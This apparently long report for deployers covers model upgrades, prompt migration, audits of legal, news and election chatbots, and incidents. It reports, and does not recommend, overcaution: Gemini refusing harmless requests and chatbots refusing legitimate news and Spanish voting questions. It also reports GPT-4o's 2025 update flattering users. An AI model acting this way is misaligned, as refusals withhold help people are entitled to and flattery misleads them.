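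Training can also improve calibration, which abstention and routing both depend on. When a developer improves a model's confidence scores, every threshold its customers set becomes more useful. These are good reasons to retrain for a developer, or for an organisation running one stable task at high volume.

These reasons are weaker for a typical deployer. Collecting good examples and testing everything the training might have disrupted may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since An, Lou and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models on four data-centre GPUs. The deployer also has to test safety, because fine-tuning can undo some of the developer's safety training, a risk that *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes from earlier research. When the developer retires the base model, the deployer has to do most of this again.

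### Old prompts on new models

A prompt is easier to carry over to a new model than retraining is, but it may not suit the new model. In advice that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic told developers that prompts written for earlier models were often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5, and suggested removing old instructions where the model did better without them. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, Anthropic also cut Claude Code's own system prompt by about 70% for its strongest models and kept the full version for weaker ones.

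Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found that a prompt that helps an older model can hurt a newer one. The prompt told the model to solve school arithmetic problems using only the information given and no outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with this prompt, against 93 with a plain request to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the prompt, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems against 96.4% with the plain request, partly because it took the rules too literally.

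The harm to GPT-5 is better established than the earlier benefit. If the two prompts were equally good, a split as uneven as four problems to none would occur one time in eight. Khan identifies the second model as a preview from October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so it isn't clear which model was tested. Even so, "answer only from the passages below" is the same kind of rule, so a deployer should check that it still helps.

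Cutting too much from a prompt is also risky. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 made results worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. After one minor update, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned that customers might have to ask for things that earlier models had done unprompted. But models follow each requirement less well as the list grows. A reasonable compromise is to keep the lines that state what the service needs, such as a link to the source page, and test whether the lines about how to reason still help.

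### Re-testing after an upgrade

A model can do much worse on some questions without its average score showing it. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent 900 test questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

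| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions that got better | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |

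Almost all of Sol's decline in following instructions disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored superficial differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but they could cause errors in software that processes the answers. The output check in GOV.UK Chat, for example, relies on a model returning the numbers of any broken rules, and could fail if a new model put them in a sentence.

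Running each question once isn't enough to find such changes. If the old model gets a question right 90% of the time and the new one 60%, a single run of each will show a right answer followed by a wrong one only 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time. A question that both models get right 80% of the time will falsely appear to have got worse 16% of the time. Fifty runs per question would take a lot of compute for a whole test set, but a deployer can do them for the few dozen questions where an error would do the most harm.

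The deployer should test the new model with the old prompt, with a shortened one, and with each of the other mitigations switched off in turn. Otherwise it can't tell whether a check still prevents errors or only adds delay and refusals. It should also reset any confidence threshold and use the same grading model throughout. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), upgraded models got wrong some judgements of search results that earlier versions had got right. In nearly all model families, these losses were greater with a detailed rubric than with a simple prompt.

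Adapting prompts to a new model takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does it. Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites only the prompts that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. It then does a final check on its current workload. Its first migration took a couple of months, but the procedure has cut that to a couple of weeks.

If a deployer puts off moving to a new model until the old one shuts down, its service may fail silently, which can be worse than a visible breakdown. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 180 migrations in open-source applications and found 14 with silent failures, where the software hid the error from users. One application answered every request to identify a breed with "Golden Retriever". A deployer can check for this fault in advance by pointing a test copy of its service at a nonexistent model and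 seeing whether the service reports an error.

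## What audits and incidents show about deployed systems

Experiments usually change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed, but customers use the whole system. In an audit, testers ask the finished product questions and grade its answers. An incident is a single failure that someone reported because it was harmful or strange enough. Audits and incidents have exposed errors in products that already had retrieval, warnings and trusted data, including some that their makers had advertised as avoiding hallucination.

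### Legal research tools with retrieval

By 2024, American lawyers could buy AI tools that search court decisions and statutes before answering a question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

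The researchers prepared 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source for its main claims. A second grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

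| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searches a smaller library, made up of articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers.

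All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Ask Practical Law AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned, even though the three articles it cited discussed the change. A lawyer who only checked that the links worked would have missed both errors.

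Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents the tool listed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. These results suggest that Lexis+ AI most needed better search, while Westlaw's tool most needed to interpret its search results better. But the researchers couldn't see which passages had reached the model, so when a tool misdescribed a case, they couldn't tell whether the search had left out the crucial paragraph or the model had failed to use it.

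One safeguard may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law, and its AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from such a decision without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to flagged cases after the model had written its answer. If so, it removed the link that would have shown readers that the rule was out of date.

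The researchers chose hard questions to find out whether retrieval had solved the problem, and they say their figures don't estimate how often such tools are wrong in ordinary use. Others have quoted the figures as if they did. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the 2025 journal version of the study and says that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17–33%. It uses the present tense, although the tests date from spring 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards.

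### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

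The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and serious accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. ASIS International reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

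The journalists tested Google's own Gemini chatbot, including how it searches and attributes claims. A company that calls a Gemini model from its own software can supply its own documents and add the links itself, so the 76% result may have little bearing on its service. The accuracy results are more relevant, but they also depend partly on what the chatbot retrieved.

This was the second round of an audit that the BBC began alone. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. This is a fairer comparison than 51% with 45%, because the 45% includes answers judged by 21 other broadcasters. It still can't show whether newer models, better search or changes to the chatbots' instructions caused the drop. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU and its members want to continue the research on a rolling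 basis.

The broadcasters have an interest in the audit's outcome, because they compete with chatbots for readers and are pressing regulators to act. This could make them stricter, especially about attribution. But they also faulted chatbots for being too cautious, and the BBC/EBU toolkit based on the audit lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions as a type of error.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

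The number of audits grew before the American elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the largest in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The testers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools questions about 63 close races, worded exactly as Google's autocomplete suggests them. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

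Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall figure of 14% therefore describes none of the products well. The announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample either, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

When asked in Spanish about voting, the products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An average across both languages would hide this unequal treatment. The audit can't show whether the cause is an over-cautious filter, a search that finds few Spanish pages, or the model itself.

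Other audits of election answers produced very different numbers. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study of four chatbots by the company Forum AI. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), written for Time magazine, reports on another study. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), written for The Washington Post, analyses more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county.

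| Reported by | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | Any fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Not naming the congressional district for an address | 48% |
| Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Nix | Incomplete or out-of-date information on voting | Nearly a third |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Wrong or out-of-date information on voting logistics | 13.9% |
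| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | A clear factual error, on any question | 5.1% |

These results are compatible because the auditors asked different questions and counted different faults. A long answer, such as a guide to every race on a ballot, also has more chances to contain an error than one that gives a single deadline. Some auditors look for hard cases on purpose. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, chose its ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

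None of these samples matches the questions people ask, which only the companies know. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who raised the elections with Claude wanted information. They were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or ballot measure. The audit of 63 close races for Congress and governor covered contests that journalists write about constantly. Errors may well be more common in obscure contests, where there is less to retrieve.

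Audits of live products find problems that few experimenters would think to create. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented survey results. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had already picked up its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. A check that compares each claim with its source would have approved those answers. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the mistakes in their voter guides to websites that also seemed to be partly AI-generated.

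### Safeguards that one product has and another lacks

NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that Anthropic had objected to the October results. The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers replied that the web interface had given comparable results.

One of Anthropic's election safeguards is a banner on claude.ai. Anthropic says the banner directs users who ask about voter registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of current information. People who use Claude through other software don't see it. The banner appears beside the answer and doesn't change it, so anyone grading only the answer's text would give the same score with or without the banner.

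Web search could matter more. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic says election questions often trigger a search, which finds material newer than the model's training data. Without a search, Claude would have to rely on its training data, which could produce errors such as an outdated deadline. The comparable results on the web interface suggest that inactive safeguards weren't the main cause. A firmer answer would require asking the same questions on the same day through both interfaces, with search on and off.

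Companies and testers had the same dispute two years earlier over whether an audit had tested the right product. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate. The answers from Meta's Llama 2 included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Meta told Quartz that the testers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because Llama 2 was a model for developers. The testers conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as chatbots, but pointed out that the public could use Llama 2 through services such as Poe.

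The companies' objection is fair for voters, most of whom use the finished chatbot, but the developer interface is the right one for a deployer to test because that is what the deployer buys. The election banner, like the claude.ai system prompt, protects only the users of Anthropic's own product. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was now available inside ChatGPT. A company that builds a voting assistant on an OpenAI model shouldn't assume that the model comes with this data.

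Supplying a system with outside data may not be enough. Schaul and Duncan found that data partnerships hadn't prevented significant errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. A feed that covers only registration deadlines can't correct errors about races or candidates.

### Invented citations in court

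The longest public record of AI errors with consequences concerns legal filings. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In an early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), a New York lawyer cited ten cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By early May 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,398. The software vendor Vaquill quotes the database's total on 10 October as 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The list therefore grew by about five cases a day in both periods. The problem is still large, but the count does not show that it accelerated during 2026.

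The count is a poor measure of how often AI invents citations. A false citation appears on the list only if the person filing it misses the error, a judge or an opponent notices and raises it, and the court addresses it in writing. If courts became more watchful, the number would rise even if lawyers made no more mistakes. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no errors, so the count of 2,184 can't be turned into an error rate.

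The list is equally weak evidence about products. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May, only four named an AI tool. Three of those tools were specialist legal products, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel, whose maker once advertised that it "does not make up facts". But a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to blame a reputable research tool, and an entry doesn't prove that the tool it names produced the citation.

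The cases are better evidence about human review. A lawyer who signs a filing has a professional duty to check it and can be punished for failing to, so lawyers have a stronger incentive than most reviewers. Professionals with even more responsibility have failed too. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia sent a case back to the trial court after finding invented and misrepresented decisions. The database attributes these errors to both a prosecutor and a judge. Successful reviews don't appear in the database, so it can't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

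### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

Courts have mostly held the person or company that used the AI responsible. The best-known decision about a customer service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

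Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

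The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal rejected this as a defence because customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Many deployers also rely on an answer, a link and a reminder to check. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a link is a poor defence when the answer contradicts the linked page.

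The tribunal didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The chatbot gave its answer in the same month that ChatGPT was released, so it probably didn't use a large language model. The case is therefore poor evidence about hallucination, but it is still relevant to liability because the tribunal's reasoning would apply to any technology.

In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised the claim was false and never published it, whereas Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money. A benefits claimant who follows wrong advice is in a position closer to Moffatt's.

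### A patch before a rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged. The programmer Simon Willison published the new wording, which included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version's weights, which took about a day.

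OpenAI explained the episode on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

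OpenAI said the prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm. It published no figures for the period of about a day when the new prompt and the faulty model were both in use, so outsiders cannot tell how much the prompt helped. Changing the prompt first still made sense, because a company can change a prompt faster than it can replace a model for hundreds of millions of users.

A deployer can copy this response only if it has an earlier version of the model to roll back to. It should ask the developer for a fixed, dated version instead of one that updates automatically, and keep the previous version working until the new one has handled real traffic for a few weeks.

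### Image generators that overcorrected

Image generators provide the clearest example of a bias mitigation that went too far, though the example doesn't show which component was at fault. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to draw white men when users asked for a firefighter or a chief executive. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a measure that it said worked "at the system level". It applied to requests that mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, and was meant to make the results reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

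OpenAI didn't explain how the measure worked, but users soon found evidence that software was adding words such as "black" or "female" to their requests before the model received them. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text, some of the signs contained those words.

A rule to diversify the people in generated images fails when the context determines a person's appearance without stating it. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for German soldiers of 1943 and received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other pictures showed America's founders as people of various races. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February and began to restore it six months later.

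Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Press accounts often said that Gemini was secretly adding words about diversity to users' requests, as DALL-E 2 seemed to have done. This is plausible, but Raghavan's explanation doesn't confirm it, because "tuning" could refer to changes in the model's weights, to instructions around the model, or to both. The fault may have come from training, so Gemini doesn't prove that system-level measures overcorrect.

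A deployer can use BBQ's method for testing stereotypes to check whether a bias mitigation overcorrects. The test needs one set of requests where variety is appropriate, such as for a firefighter, and another where the context fixes the answer, such as for a medieval English king. A mitigation that improves results on the first set but worsens them on the second needs a narrower rule.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

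Outsiders can rarely tell which part of a system failed, but a deployer can if it records the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the router's decision and the result of every check for each answer. It can then rerun a failed query, changing one part at a time.

Suppose a carer complains that an assistant gave her the wrong earnings limit. The deployer runs her question 20 times without changing anything, and the assistant gives the wrong limit 18 times. With a stronger model, it gives the wrong limit 17 times. When the deployer instead replaces the outdated passage that the search returned with this year's page, it gives the wrong limit once. The outdated passage is the main cause, and buying a stronger model would have wasted money.

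Some failures have more than one cause. If the search returned an old page and the output check didn't compare the page's date with the current tax year, fixing either one would have prevented the error. The deployer should usually fix both, because the next old page may come from a source that the repaired search doesn't cover.

A complaint also doesn't reveal how many other people received the same answer without noticing the error. The deployer has to search its logs for similar questions, check a random sample of the answers and contact anyone who may have lost money. It should then add the carer's question to its permanent test set, because its own testers hadn't thought to ask it.
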